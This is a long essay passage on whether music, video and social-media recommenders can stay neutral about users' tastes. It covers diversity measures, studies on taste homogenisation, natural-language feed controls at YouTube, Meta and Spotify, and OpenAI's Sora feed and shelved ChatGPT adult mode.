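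The choice of similarity measure can determine which song plays next. At a weight of 0.7, C beats B only if its similarity to the first song is below about 0.32. If a measure based on playlists put that similarity at 0.2 and one based on tempo and instruments put it at 0.4, the service would play C under the playlist measure and B under the other.

The measures often agree, so they are not arbitrary. Anderson and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation (−0.77) between their score and the entropy of a listener's genres. It is negative because a high score means narrow listening, while high entropy means varied listening. The choice of measure may not matter much for averages over millions of people, but it can decide whether one listener is offered a second Bartók quartet because it differs from the Haydn or denied it because it is too similar to what she already hears. Dworkin faces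 the same difficulty in saying what makes a whole culture rich.

### The devoted fan

Suppose a listener has played little but Wagner for thirty years, knows that other music exists, and doesn't want it. Curiosity about new things is one ideal of how to live with music, and long devotion to a few works is another. A service that plays her less Wagner on the grounds that breadth is good for people favors the first ideal over the second, even though it ranks no composer above any other.

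Raz's theory gives the service little help here, because the listener already has an adequate range of options and autonomy does not require her to keep sampling them.

Devoted listeners also seem to lose more from variety than others do. Anderson and colleagues ran a one-week test on 540,000 users of Spotify's free service who played its playlists of hits from particular decades. Choosing songs close to a listener's own taste, rather than the most popular ones, raised the number of songs played by 26 per cent for specialists and by 10 per cent for generalists. The test did not add variety for its own sake, but it suggests that specialists lose more when a service moves away from what they like. Free users could also skip only a limited number of songs an hour, so unwelcome surprises were harder to avoid.

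A single weight for everybody would therefore be hard to defend as neutral. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) finds that people with different needs for discovery discover music in different ways, and suggests that a service could infer a person's interest in unfamiliar music from her streams. That would spare the Wagner fan, but the inference will be poor if the service has hardly ever played her anything else.

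*Exploration on Demand* (2025) instead gives users control over exploration. In its tests, lists with exploration won 73 per cent of comparisons between five-item lists for users with long histories. They did worse for users with short histories, who might be expected to need exploration most. These results are weak evidence of what users would have preferred, because a language model made the judgements for them.

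The fan may be devoted to Wagner only because a service kept playing him. Anderson and colleagues found that the variety in a person's listening changed slowly, with a correlation of 0.56 between one July and the next, and took this as a sign of an inherent trait. But they measured it on Spotify, where a recommender that kept serving the same kind of music would also produce stable scores. So a neutral service has some reason to offer her something else from time to time. If she turns it down, the service has no neutral reason to keep offering it every evening.

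### Does hearing more change what people like?

Many defenders of variety hope it will broaden people's taste as well as their playlists. The podcast experiment offers some evidence about this, because Holtz and colleagues followed the users for about eleven weeks after the experiment ended.

During the experiment, people with the personalised shelf also played about 10 per cent more podcasts from other parts of the app, such as search. Holtz and colleagues thought recommendations might therefore affect what people look for on their own. But after the experiment ended, the differences between the groups shrank quickly and some disappeared, so the researchers concluded that brief exposure to the shelf had not changed people's long-term listening.

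The experiment was a weak test of whether exposure changes taste. The shelf disappeared as soon as a user played or followed any podcast, and even in the personalised group people played only about one podcast for every ten users. Spotify then withdrew the shelf for a while and brought back the personalised version for everyone in late May, which would have made any lasting difference between the groups harder to detect. The experiment shows that two weeks of suggestions had little lasting effect, but ten years of daily playlists still might have one.

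More recent tests still leave the long-term effects uncertain. *Breaking the Loop* (2026) compares ways of giving new music more exposure on YouTube Music's home page, but each main test lasted only two weeks. The paper acknowledges that effects on how long users stay, or on how much their repertoire grows, would take longer to appear.

Spotify has meanwhile begun to recommend podcasts partly by whether people will form a lasting habit of listening to them. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a method for predicting this early, which the company tested on hundreds of millions of users over two months and then adopted. The method's success suggests that some podcasts keep listeners better than others and that a service can find out which, but it does not show that anyone came to enjoy a kind of podcast they would otherwise have disliked.

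The case for variety depends on how much exposure changes taste, which is uncertain. If exposure hardly changes taste, a service can give variety more weight without much worry, but the listener gains only a wider choice for the evening. If exposure changes taste a good deal, variety could do her far more good, but whoever sets the weight is helping to decide what she will love in five years and would find it much harder to claim that the choice is still hers.

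### Captivated listeners

The philosopher Anthony Cross, writing in the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism*, thinks recommenders already have such effects. Streaming services offer so much that people need help choosing, and the services present recommendation as the solution. But most popular recommenders are designed to captivate their users. They suggest works, and ways of engaging with them, that are attractive at first and take no effort. Cross argues that this gradually reshapes people's aesthetic personalities and ties them to the platform. People who rely too much on these recommenders explore less, lose some of their aesthetic autonomy and end up less satisfied by art.

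The Spotify studies support part of this. Anderson and colleagues found that people broaden their listening mostly by choosing music for themselves. This fits Cross's worry about exploration, although the finding can't show whether choosing for themselves leads people to listen more broadly or the reverse. The claim about reshaped personalities has less support, because the effects of the podcast shelf faded quickly.

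The charge about autonomy could be correct even if nobody's taste changes. A listener may like the same music she liked ten years ago but no longer decide what to play. Adding variety would expose her to more kinds of music, but she wouldn't explore any more than before, because the service also chooses the surprises. Browsing in a record shop produced fewer good matches, but she had to work out what she wanted before buying it.

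Arielli (2018), in *Taste and the algorithm*, gives recommenders more credit, suggesting that a platform can work almost as a tool of introspection by showing people patterns in their taste they had not noticed. Spotify's taste profiles, for example, include scales for how mainstream a user's music is and how much novelty she prefers. But he adds that platforms sort tastes by categories the user didn't choose, often to increase consumption. He compares them to a telescope that first extends a person's sight and ends up pointing at her. The comparison suggests a modest remedy, letting listeners see their own profiles. A listener who learns that nine-tenths of her music comes from one decade can decide whether that bothers her.

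It would be better to measure whether variety and surprise make listeners more autonomous than to infer it from the variety of their playlists. Varshney's *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (2020) proposes adapting the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a psychological questionnaire. It measures how far people's actions fit their own values, how much interest they take in their own experience and how easily others control them. A service could compare two versions of its app by giving the questionnaire to users of each. The answers would be self-reports, and a listener strongly influenced by the app might still report feeling free, but they would at least be evidence about autonomy, which a count of genres is not.

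### Are tastes becoming more alike?

A recommender can give each person more variety while reducing variety across users. Holtz and colleagues imagine four users who each consume a different item (A, B, C or D). If a recommender moves all four to A and B, each consumes a wider variety, but they all consume the same items and nobody consumes C or D. A service that checks only the diversity of each user's list would count this as an improvement.

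Their own experiment found the opposite pattern: each person's choices became narrower, and people differed more from one another. In another field experiment they mention, by Lee and Hosanagar, recommendations maintained or increased the variety of each person's choices but reduced variety overall. The results may differ partly because one study counted categories and the other counted sales of particular products.

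*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports another large experiment, this one on video. It compared two groups among 8.6 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept an unchanged recommender, and the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements reduced the concentration of plays on a few titles by 1.2 per cent on a standard index and raised viewing time by 0.37 per cent. The gains went mostly to moderately popular titles, while the least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing.

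Aridor and colleagues explain that a recommender suggests hits when it has too little data to tell who would like something else. As it gets better at using limited data, it can match more people with less famous titles. The researchers all worked at Netflix, but the random assignment makes their finding hard to dismiss. However, the finding is about a slight improvement to an already good recommender, so it doesn't show what people would watch without one.

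The finding also counts against a popular argument that personalisation pushes everyone's tastes towards the average. In *Temperature Zero for Culture* (Leek, 2026), the data scientist Lauren Leek points out that a system trained to minimise squared error predicts an average, and concludes that it falls back towards the crowd's taste when it is uncertain about someone. She is right about that, but the system predicts an average based on the data it has about that person, so its predictions should move away from the crowd's average as it gets more data. Leek also finds that two London high streets picked at random share almost half their mix of food places. That figure describes a single point in time, so it cannot show that the streets are becoming more alike, or that recommenders are responsible.

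Leek's argument about feedback is stronger, since a system that shows popular things more often will record more people choosing them. Researchers can study this over long periods only by simulation. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners using real purchase and listening histories. At the end of a run, users who followed recommendations more often could appear to have more varied consumption than those who followed them less often. But individual users' consumption became less varied over the course of each run, whichever algorithm the researchers used.

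How often users followed recommendations mainly affected how varied they were initially, and had much less effect on the decline. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from the rule for how simulated users choose for themselves. Under that rule, 80 per cent of the items they consider are either popular with everyone or already familiar to them. An earlier study, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), found that some algorithms made users much more alike, while others made them less alike when relied on heavily. So there may be no general answer to whether personalisation makes tastes converge.

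The answer also depends on what people would otherwise listen to. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) reports that people who take up Spotify hear a larger range of music, which by itself makes their listening more likely to overlap with other people's. With that effect adjusted for, their listening becomes less similar. *Follow the guides* (2021) compares streaming histories with popular French radio stations. The stations were generally more repetitive than the streaming users, but often played more songs by less popular artists. Someone who switched from radio to streaming might therefore hear less repetition but also fewer songs by less popular artists.

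There is much less evidence about AI-generated suggestions. Varshney cites an experiment in which people's writing became shorter, more predictable and less colourful when software proposed their next words. This shows that suggestions can affect what people produce, but it is not direct evidence of what they enjoy. Predictable writing is also not quite the same as writing that resembles everybody else's, though the two are likely to go together if the software offers everyone the same words.

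Varshney also notes that a recommendation can be new to each person and still be the same for everybody. If an assistant answered every request for something unexpected with the same obscure Bartók recording, it would score well on novelty, at least until the recording became famous, and its users would gradually come to share a taste for it. A public broadcaster that valued commonality might welcome this, but someone who wanted many different musical cultures to survive would not. The score for a single listener's next song can't be used to settle that disagreement, because it contains no information about what anyone else is hearing.

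## Feeds that take instructions: acting on the tastes users want to have

A listener who wants to learn to enjoy string quartets can now tell some services so. In 2025 and 2026, YouTube, Meta and Spotify introduced controls that let people describe in ordinary words what they want to see or hear. If the listener asks for quartets, the service has a reason to play them that doesn't depend on judging quartets better than pop. But people often ask for one thing and click on another, so the company has to decide whether to act on the request or the clicks.

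### What the controls accept

YouTube began testing its custom feed in November 2025, according to ARY News' *YouTube tests 'Your Custom Feed' to let users create feeds* (2025). It released the feature in the US in May 2026, according to Android Authority's *YouTube now lets you create a 'custom feed' about anything you want* (2026). A user types a prompt, such as a request for guided meditations under ten minutes, and gets a separate feed alongside her normal one. YouTube allows one custom feed at a time, and the prompt expires after 30 days of inactivity. YouTube adds the videos she watches there to her watch history, and they may influence her main recommendations. According to Thurrott's *YouTube Launches AI-Powered Custom Feed in the US*, the feature works only for people who have turned on their watch and search history, so a user cannot give YouTube instructions without also letting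 it record what she watches and searches for.

Meta's controls change the ordinary feed. Instagram's Your Algorithm starts with a list of interests that AI has inferred from the user's activity. Tessa Lyons, a vice president of product at Instagram, said in Good Morning America's *Instagram gives users control of their algorithms in new feature* (2025) that users could remove any interests the AI got wrong. They can also type in topics they want to see more or less of. El Comercio's *Instagram ahora también permite personalizar el algoritmo del ‘feed’* reports that changes made for Reels, the app's short videos, also apply to its Explore section.

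Facebook's version accepts free text, which a large language model interprets. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) says the system combines this text with what it already infers from likes, comments, viewing and thousands of other signals, and that recommendations can change within the same session. Meta does not say how much weight the system gives a request relative to a click.

On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can change what their feeds show by writing "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by a request. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), the request adjusts the user's feed for three days, and other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. Connor Hayes, who runs Threads, says in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that Meta rejects requests for material it does not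 recommend or has too little of. He adds that if users engage with many of the posts they asked for, the main algorithm should keep showing them such posts after the three days.

Spotify's Taste Profile, which the company announced as a test for paying subscribers in New Zealand, shows a listener how Spotify understands her taste. She can say where it is wrong, ask for more or less of something, or mention a current aim such as training for a marathon. Spotify's *A New Era of Personalization* says that her input affects what the homepage prioritizes and that she can ignore the feature.

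Spotify had already learned that even a complete record of what people play can be a poor guide to what they like. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) describes complaints from listeners whose recommendations changed because they used music to fall asleep, played it for their children or shared an account. The company let them exclude playlists, and later single tracks, from their taste profiles, but this only reduces the effect of that listening on recommendations.

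### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire, which is a kind of higher-order preference. A man reaching for his phone at midnight wants to watch another clip, and may also wish he didn't want to. Frankfurt was most interested in cases where someone wants a particular desire to move him to act. He imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving for a drug in order to understand them, but doesn't want to take it. Unlike this doctor, someone who asks a feed for more documentaries usually hopes to act on the desire by watching them.

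Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, uses Frankfurt's idea to explain how recommenders affect people's ability to be authentic. Part of authenticity, on this account, is acting on desires that one endorses on reflection. Brown argues that recommenders work against this by design, because they rely mainly on behaviour that doesn't reveal what people endorse. For example, a log of somebody watching a video for twelve seconds looks the same whether he enjoys videos like it, thinks them a waste of time but finds this one eye-catching, is watching because he hates it, or left it on the screen when his wife started talking to him.

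More data would solve part of this problem, since a wife's interruptions won't fall on the same kind of video every evening. But it would not help with regret, because a person who regrets her late-night viewing every night still produces a long, consistent record of that viewing.

Brown goes further and says that our second-order desires make us who we really are, even when we fail to act on them. This claim is too strong. A man may love romance novels and wish he didn't because his family made fun of them. His wish to be rid of the taste is second-order, but it might be less authentic than the taste itself. Bourdieu would expect many people's wish to enjoy documentaries to have a similar origin.

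Brown partly allows for this by also counting self-understanding as part of authenticity, and thinks recommenders sometimes help people understand themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". The recommendations led her to question her sexuality, and she then worked out the answer for herself.

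They can also mislead. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Not knowing this, Farah concludes from the posts that she behaves like a conservative, and cuts down contact with her conservative relatives. Brown therefore wants recommenders to come with an explanation of what "similar users" means. Instagram's list and Spotify's profile are a start, because people can see what the company has inferred about them. But a list of interests would not tell Farah whether the system inferred them from her viewing or her address.

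Brown acknowledges some tension between control and self-discovery. House would probably not have asked for a sapphic playlist before she had begun to wonder about herself. As a remedy, Brown proposes that the system point out a pattern in what someone watches and ask whether they want more of it.

### She asks for documentaries and watches clips

Suppose a user asks her feed for long documentaries, and the feed scores each video by

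score = chance that she watches it, judging by past behaviour + k × fit with her request

Here fit is 1 for a long documentary and 0 for a short clip, and k is the weight the company gives to requests. The formula and figures are invented. With k at 0.5, documentaries rank highest at first. She scrolls past most of them and watches the clips below, and the behavioural estimates change accordingly.

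| | Chance she watches a documentary | Chance she watches a clip | Documentary's score | Clip's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the day she asks | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| A week later | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

After a week, the clips are back at the top of her feed. The company still gives her request the same weight, but the request no longer puts documentaries first, and nobody has told her. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) makes this complaint about systems that treat an instruction as one more signal, since the user cannot tell when other signals will outweigh it.

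The company could obey the request and keep documentaries first. This is right if the clips tempt her and she regrets them afterwards. There is evidence that many people want this kind of help. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set hard-to-override limits on their own screen time. Without being paid to, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. But the limits applied to how long people used their phones, and people may feel differently about limits on what they watch.

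Obeying her request for documentaries is wrong if she has tried three and found that she doesn't like them, because she now knows more about her taste than when she made the request. Or she may want clips on the bus and documentaries on Sundays, or the feed may have offered her bad documentaries. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter who asked Instagram for snowboarding got a clip of freestyle skiing labelled as snowboarding. Scrolling past that clip wouldn't show a lack of interest in snowboarding.

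A feed that follows the user's behaviour adapts well when she changes her mind, but it treats every lapse as a change of mind. Asking her again can distinguish the two, though this bothers her. Suppose a month of the right feed is worth 10 to her, a month of the wrong feed is worth nothing, and the annoyance of being asked subtracts 1. Suppose also that she answers eight times in ten, and that when she doesn't, the service picks the feed she more likely wants.

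| Chance she still wants documentaries | Obey the request | Obey the behaviour | Ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 8.9 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 | 8.9 |

On these figures, the service should ask unless it is more than 87.5 per cent sure of the answer. If it asked five times in the month and learned nothing after the first answer, the total burden of the questions would be 5 and asking would never be worthwhile. Facebook already does a little of this, since it may ask people for more detail after they mark a post as interesting or not.

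The table assumes that her answer is correct, but whether it is may depend on when the service asks. She may say she wants clips if asked at midnight in the middle of one, and documentaries if asked on Sunday morning, so the company can influence her answer by choosing when to ask.

She could settle much of this herself when she makes the request. Trattner thinks an instruction should have a clear scope and duration, because seeing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests. A pause would last as long as she had said, whatever she clicked on, while a milder request to see less could still adapt to her behaviour. She might also ask for documentaries first on weekday evenings until the end of November. Obeying her until then would respect her decision, and asking her in December whether to continue would be little trouble. Requests on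 Threads last only three days, which is too short for this. YouTube's custom feed would give her somewhere to find documentaries, but her usual feed would still be one tap away.

None of these policies requires anyone to think documentaries are better than clips. A neutral service would have to protect the opposite request just as firmly. If an overworked lawyer asks for silly videos but keeps clicking on reports of court cases, the service should still offer her silly videos. A company that held people only to their more respectable requests would be promoting a view of how to live.

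### Learning to like quartets on purpose

Some people ask for a taste whose value they cannot yet see. Philosopher Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) discusses a student who takes a music class because she wants to appreciate classical music. The music doesn't yet move her as she hopes it will. If she got a good grade but still felt nothing, she would think something had gone wrong. Callard calls this aspiration, the process of trying to acquire a value one does not yet fully grasp.

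According to Callard, the student acts on "proleptic", or anticipatory, reasons, based on a value she will understand properly only later. Part of her reason is something that appeals to her now, such as admiration for her teacher. The rest is the worth of the music, which she takes on trust and expects to hear for herself. She knows her present reasons are inadequate and hopes to replace them with better ones.

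Behaviour is an especially poor guide to what such a person wants. She may skip a slow movement because she can't yet follow it. A recommender that learns from skips would then stop offering her quartets when she most needed practice.

A service could instead help her roughly as a teacher would. Suppose she asks for eight weeks of help learning to like string quartets. The service could start with a short, lively movement, play it again a few days later, and tell her to listen for when the cello takes over the tune. If she skipped a lot, it could choose easier pieces without concluding that she disliked quartets. At the end it would ask whether she wanted to go on.

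This plan would pass Colburn's test because the listener chooses the aim, knows how the service is pursuing it and does the listening herself. In Haley's pyramid the BBC chose the aim, and most of the Light Programme's audience had never asked to move up to opera.

Somebody still has to decide that Haydn makes a better start than late Beethoven, but this is a judgement about teaching, and a neutralist can accept it as a means to an end that the listener chose. Knowing when to stop is harder. If she feels nothing after eight weeks, she cannot tell whether another month would help or whether quartets will never move her. A company that earns its money from subscriptions has an incentive to suggest another month, so it would be safer for the lessons to end unless she renews them.

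People can also aspire to things that are bad for them. Someone might ask for help becoming a committed conspiracy theorist, and work at it as hard as the music student. Callard's account helps explain why this change would be his own doing, which it would not be if a feed had converted him without his trying. But being his own doing does not make the change worth having, and Raz would see little value in autonomy used this way. A service that refuses the request needs a reason other than that the change would not be his own, such as a concern for truth.

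### Choice engines

Cass Sunstein's "choice engines" would also help people who have not asked for anything. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* summarises and criticises the idea, which comes from Sunstein's paper "Liberal AI". Sunstein starts from an argument he finds in Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek, that people should choose for themselves because they know their own circumstances best. AI may come to know some things about people better than they do, including what information they lack, which biases affect them and what they will want next year. A choice engine would use this knowledge to steer each person towards what she would choose if she were well informed and free of those biases, while leaving every option open.

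The essay's example is someone who eats sensibly all day and loses control at ten in the evening. A choice engine would leave her alone until then. A video service could similarly turn off autoplay at eleven only for viewers who regret staying up, whereas an ordinary nudge cannot be so selective.

Choice engines are paternalistic, but they need not be perfectionist, since the ends they serve are supposed to be the person's own. Sunstein doesn't want Bach in his feed, for example, so a choice engine built for him would have no reason to put it there. He warns about manipulation, self-interested designers and biases in the AI itself, and calls for regulation.

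Cosmos Institute replies that Sunstein uses only part of Mill's argument. In *On Liberty*, Mill also argues that people develop judgement and feeling by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. A woman who takes an engine's advice on a car may get a better car. If she does the same with every important decision for ten years, she will still be free to ignore the advice but may no longer be able to tell when she should. The better the engine's advice is, the more reason she has to rely on it, and the less practice she gets at choosing for herself.

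The essay cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice problems and 17 per cent lower on an exam without it. Students who used a version that gave hints designed by teachers did about as well on the exam as those who practised without AI. The harm seems to depend on whether the software supplies answers or helps people find them. The experiment concerned schoolwork, so it is only indirect evidence about taste.

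The criticism goes too far if it is applied to every decision. Few people become wiser by comparing mobile phone tariffs, and someone who leaves this to software can spend the time playing the piano. The criticism is much stronger when applied to taste. Software can be right about a car's repair costs whatever the buyer thinks, but a listener has to listen to a quartet to find out what she hears in it. If software does all the choosing, she may never learn to say what she likes.

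Cosmos Institute also asks who decides what counts as a bias. When a tired nurse watches clips at midnight, she may be giving in to an impulse, or she may be resting in a way that suits her. A choice engine has to classify it as one or the other, and if she accepts that classification for years, she may come to believe it. Letting her give instructions partly avoids this problem, because she says which habits she wants help with. But an engine that acted only on instructions would give up much of what Sunstein wants, which is to help people who do not realise they are making a mistake.

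### Most people may never ask

YouTube, Meta and Spotify did not report in their announcements how many people use the controls or whether users like their feeds better afterwards. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* predicts that people won't use Instagram's control and suggests that Meta may be counting on this, but gives no figures. Brown cites Stray and colleagues' finding that many users see no value in the controls they have. That finding concerned older controls, such as buttons for seeing fewer similar posts, and typing a sentence may be easier or more useful. The screen-time experiment also suggests that people will use a control if it actually restricts what they do.

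A good study would give the controls to a random sample of users and ask them some months later whether they got the feed they wanted. Trattner suggests testing whether an excluded topic comes back early, and whether asking for less of something reduces it compared with a suitable baseline.

Until most people use the controls, the company's defaults determine what most people see. Trattner accepts that better controls cannot replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings. A legal right to switch off profiling cannot replace them either. So a neutral policy for users who write instructions does not settle what the company should do for everyone else.

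The company also decides which instructions to accept. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, reports that users cannot ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has written that people used to be able to shape their experience by choosing whom to follow, but that this "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over. If so, Instagram doesn't accept the request that would do most to restore that influence. YouTube says it is monitoring how its custom feed affects views, watch time and revenue. If it withdrew the feature because people watched less, it would be respecting their requests only while they were profitable.

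The system also partly shapes what people ask for. Instagram starts them off with a list based on their past behaviour, YouTube suggests prompts, and Threads invites them to copy other people's requests. Brown cites psychological research on preferences that people form only when asked about them, so asking people about documentaries may create the preference they then report. People also seldom ask for things they have never come across. Elster's point about adaptive preferences applies to what they say they want as well as to what they click on.

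A neutralist can answer that an aim a person has put into words, and can take back, is still a better guide than a click. This is a good reason to offer the controls and take instructions seriously, but it doesn't settle what to show the pop listener who has never heard a quartet and so never asks for one. She might type one of YouTube's own sample prompts, "give me something different beyond my usual feed". That would permit YouTube to choose something unfamiliar, but YouTube would still need a standard for choosing between a quartet and a video about volcanoes.

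## OpenAI's video feed and its adult mode: may a company choose for its users?

When OpenAI ran a video app called Sora, it published a standard that favoured videos that would inspire people to make their own over videos that would merely keep them scrolling. About two weeks after the app launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with its chatbot, ChatGPT, by saying that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world". OpenAI seems to have promoted a view of how people should spend their time on Sora while disclaiming any right to promote one on ChatGPT.

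### A feed for people who make things

OpenAI launched the app in the United States and Canada on September 30, 2025. Users described a short video, which could include themselves or their friends, and the app generated it. O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*, reported that the company promised to poll users on their wellbeing and to recommend friends' posts ahead of strangers'.

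OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) describes a ranking that favours "creativity and active participation, not passive scrolling". The system used signals such as views, likes, comments and remixes to predict whether a user would enjoy a video and want to make something of her own from it. It could also draw on her ChatGPT history unless she turned this off, and she could tell it what she was in the mood for. OpenAI gave no weights, so an outsider could not tell how much a likely remix counted compared with a likely view.

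Altman wrote in his launch post, *Sora 2*, that people are natural-born creators and that creating is important to their satisfaction. He wanted the feed to help users with their long-term goals, for example by showing fitness videos to someone who wanted to get fit. But if a user truly wanted only to "doom scroll and be angry", OpenAI would help with that too, because it did not want to be paternalistic about what the user considered time well spent.

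Altman also said that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better. If they did not, he pledged that OpenAI would change the app, and close it if the changes failed.

This lets users judge the app, but the result depends on which users OpenAI asks. Suppose 1,000 people try the app and 600 leave within six months. If 70 per cent of those who stay and 20 per cent of those who left say it improved their lives, the app passes among current users. It fails if OpenAI asks everyone who tried it, because only 40 per cent of them say it improved their lives.

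OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it would close Sora, about a week before the app's first users could look back on six months of using it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the company wanted to narrow its focus, and Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) gave similar reasons and said the research team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. The app closed on April 26, and the service that let other developers use the model was scheduled to close on September 24 (Çelebi, *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end*, 2026).

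Çelebi also reports that OpenAI closed Sora to avoid building addictive features, but in an interview excerpted in iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026), Altman said the closure was "all about compute". He also said that OpenAI had earlier considered putting Sora into ChatGPT, and had realised that this would create incentives to make decisions "to win that we just didn't want to make". So he did think that competition would push against the feed's principles, but he was talking about the ChatGPT version, which OpenAI never released.

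Sora was also losing users. Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026) reports that it passed a million downloads quickly but had dropped out of the top 100 iPhone apps in the US by January 2026. Çelebi reports that its user base fell from one million to under 500,000. Neither source compares Sora's feed ranking with one built to maximise viewing. People may have left because the feed ranking bored them, or because the novelty of seeing themselves in generated videos wore off, which would have happened under any ranking.

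### The adult mode

Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would let adults have sexually explicit conversations with ChatGPT, on the principle of treating adult users like adults. Critics included the businessman Mark Cuban, who doubted that the company could keep children out. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Altman replied by comparing the plan to age limits for films. He said that OpenAI would still forbid content that harms others and would treat people in mental-health crises differently. His position is close to Mill's harm principle, with an exception for people who may be temporarily unable to judge for themselves.

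The plan departed less from OpenAI's rules than the reaction suggests. *Model Spec* is the company's written account of how its models should behave. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, OpenAI already classed erotica as "sensitive", and the only content it prohibited outright was sexual content involving minors.

OpenAI first scheduled the adult mode for December 2025 and then for the first quarter of 2026. In March it postponed the feature again to work on higher priorities, Android Authority reported. On March 25, the day after the Sora announcement, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. The company said it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. According to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a newspaper column of September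 6, the feature still had no launch date.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several reasons for the decision, and they differ in what they imply about users' tastes. The last column of the table lists what would remove each reason.

| Reported reason | Whom it concerns | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The age check mistook some minors for adults | Children | A reliable age check |
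| Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios | The law and third parties | Better filters |
| Users might form unhealthy emotional attachments | The adult user herself | Research finding little risk |
| Investors saw little profit and a risk to OpenAI's reputation | The company | More profit or less stigma |
| Some staff doubted that erotica served the company's mission | The company's idea of worthwhile work | A change of mind about the mission |

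The first two reasons are about preventing harm, and someone who considers erotica a perfectly good pastime could accept both. The first is also serious in practice. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's system took minors for adults in about 12 per cent of cases, and that ChatGPT had 100 million under-age users a week. At that rate, the system would treat about 12 million of them as adults. The problem persisted in October 2026, when The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* described a test by the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Testers using accounts registered to adults told ChatGPT that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged their age in its replies, but OpenAI's system did not move the accounts to the version for teenagers.

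The worry about attachment may be paternalistic, since it concerns the adult user's own good. OpenAI's advisers on wellbeing unanimously opposed the adult mode, and one feared that it would turn ChatGPT into a "sexy suicide coach". A company facing lawsuits over users' deaths has reason to take that seriously. But the worry applies to vulnerable people, and withholding the mode also denies it to adults who are not vulnerable.

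Only the last reason might involve a judgement that the taste is not worth serving, and even then, the staff may just have thought the company had more important things to build. So the shelving does not show that OpenAI abandoned its disclaimer. The company would be judging people's taste if it had a reliable age check and good evidence that explicit chats did adults no harm, but still refused to offer them because it thought erotica was beneath people.

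### Are the two positions consistent?

The word "elected" is central to Altman's remark. He denied that his company had the authority to police erotica, but he did not claim that erotica is as good as anything else. Many critics of perfectionist politics argue the same way about the state. But if OpenAI needs a mandate to rule out erotica, it is fair to ask why it doesn't need one to favour creativity.

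Raz could answer that encouraging is different from forbidding, since Sora's users could scroll past every invitation to make a video, but refusing to supply erotica forbids nothing either. A publisher of cookery books who turns down an erotic novel is not policing anybody, and an adult whom ChatGPT refuses can get what she wants from one of the smaller companies that offer it. She also knows that she has been refused, whereas someone whose feed quietly favours creative videos may not notice that anybody has made a choice.

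A more convincing way to reconcile the two is to treat creativity as a default that users could change. Altman presented creating as valuable because it satisfies people. That could be false of a particular user, and he was willing to let her overrule it. On this reading, he was predicting what people would enjoy, not claiming that a life of making things is better than a life of watching them. He may also have had a business reason, because an app that shows only its users' videos needs some users to make them. We can't tell from the ranking alone which of these reasons mattered most.

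This reading fits most of what OpenAI published, though PC Gamer's *OpenAI's new video generation tool Sora 2 is here* found Altman's post at odds with the company's stated aim to "maximize creation, not consumption". It also requires the company to make many judgments about its users, such as whether a person scrolling angrily at midnight "truly" wants to.

OpenAI's list of content it might remove from the feed is harder to reconcile with neutrality, because users could not overrule it. Most of the list concerns abuse or danger, such as bullying and graphic violence, but it also includes "low quality content where the primary purpose is engagement bait". If bait means videos that promise one thing and show another, removing it protects viewers from deception. If it means videos that are cheap, silly and hard to stop watching, then OpenAI was refusing to cater to a taste, despite having promised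 not to patronise this product's users.

### Does a feed govern?

None of this would matter much if OpenAI, which cannot tax or punish anyone as a state can, had no duty of neutrality.

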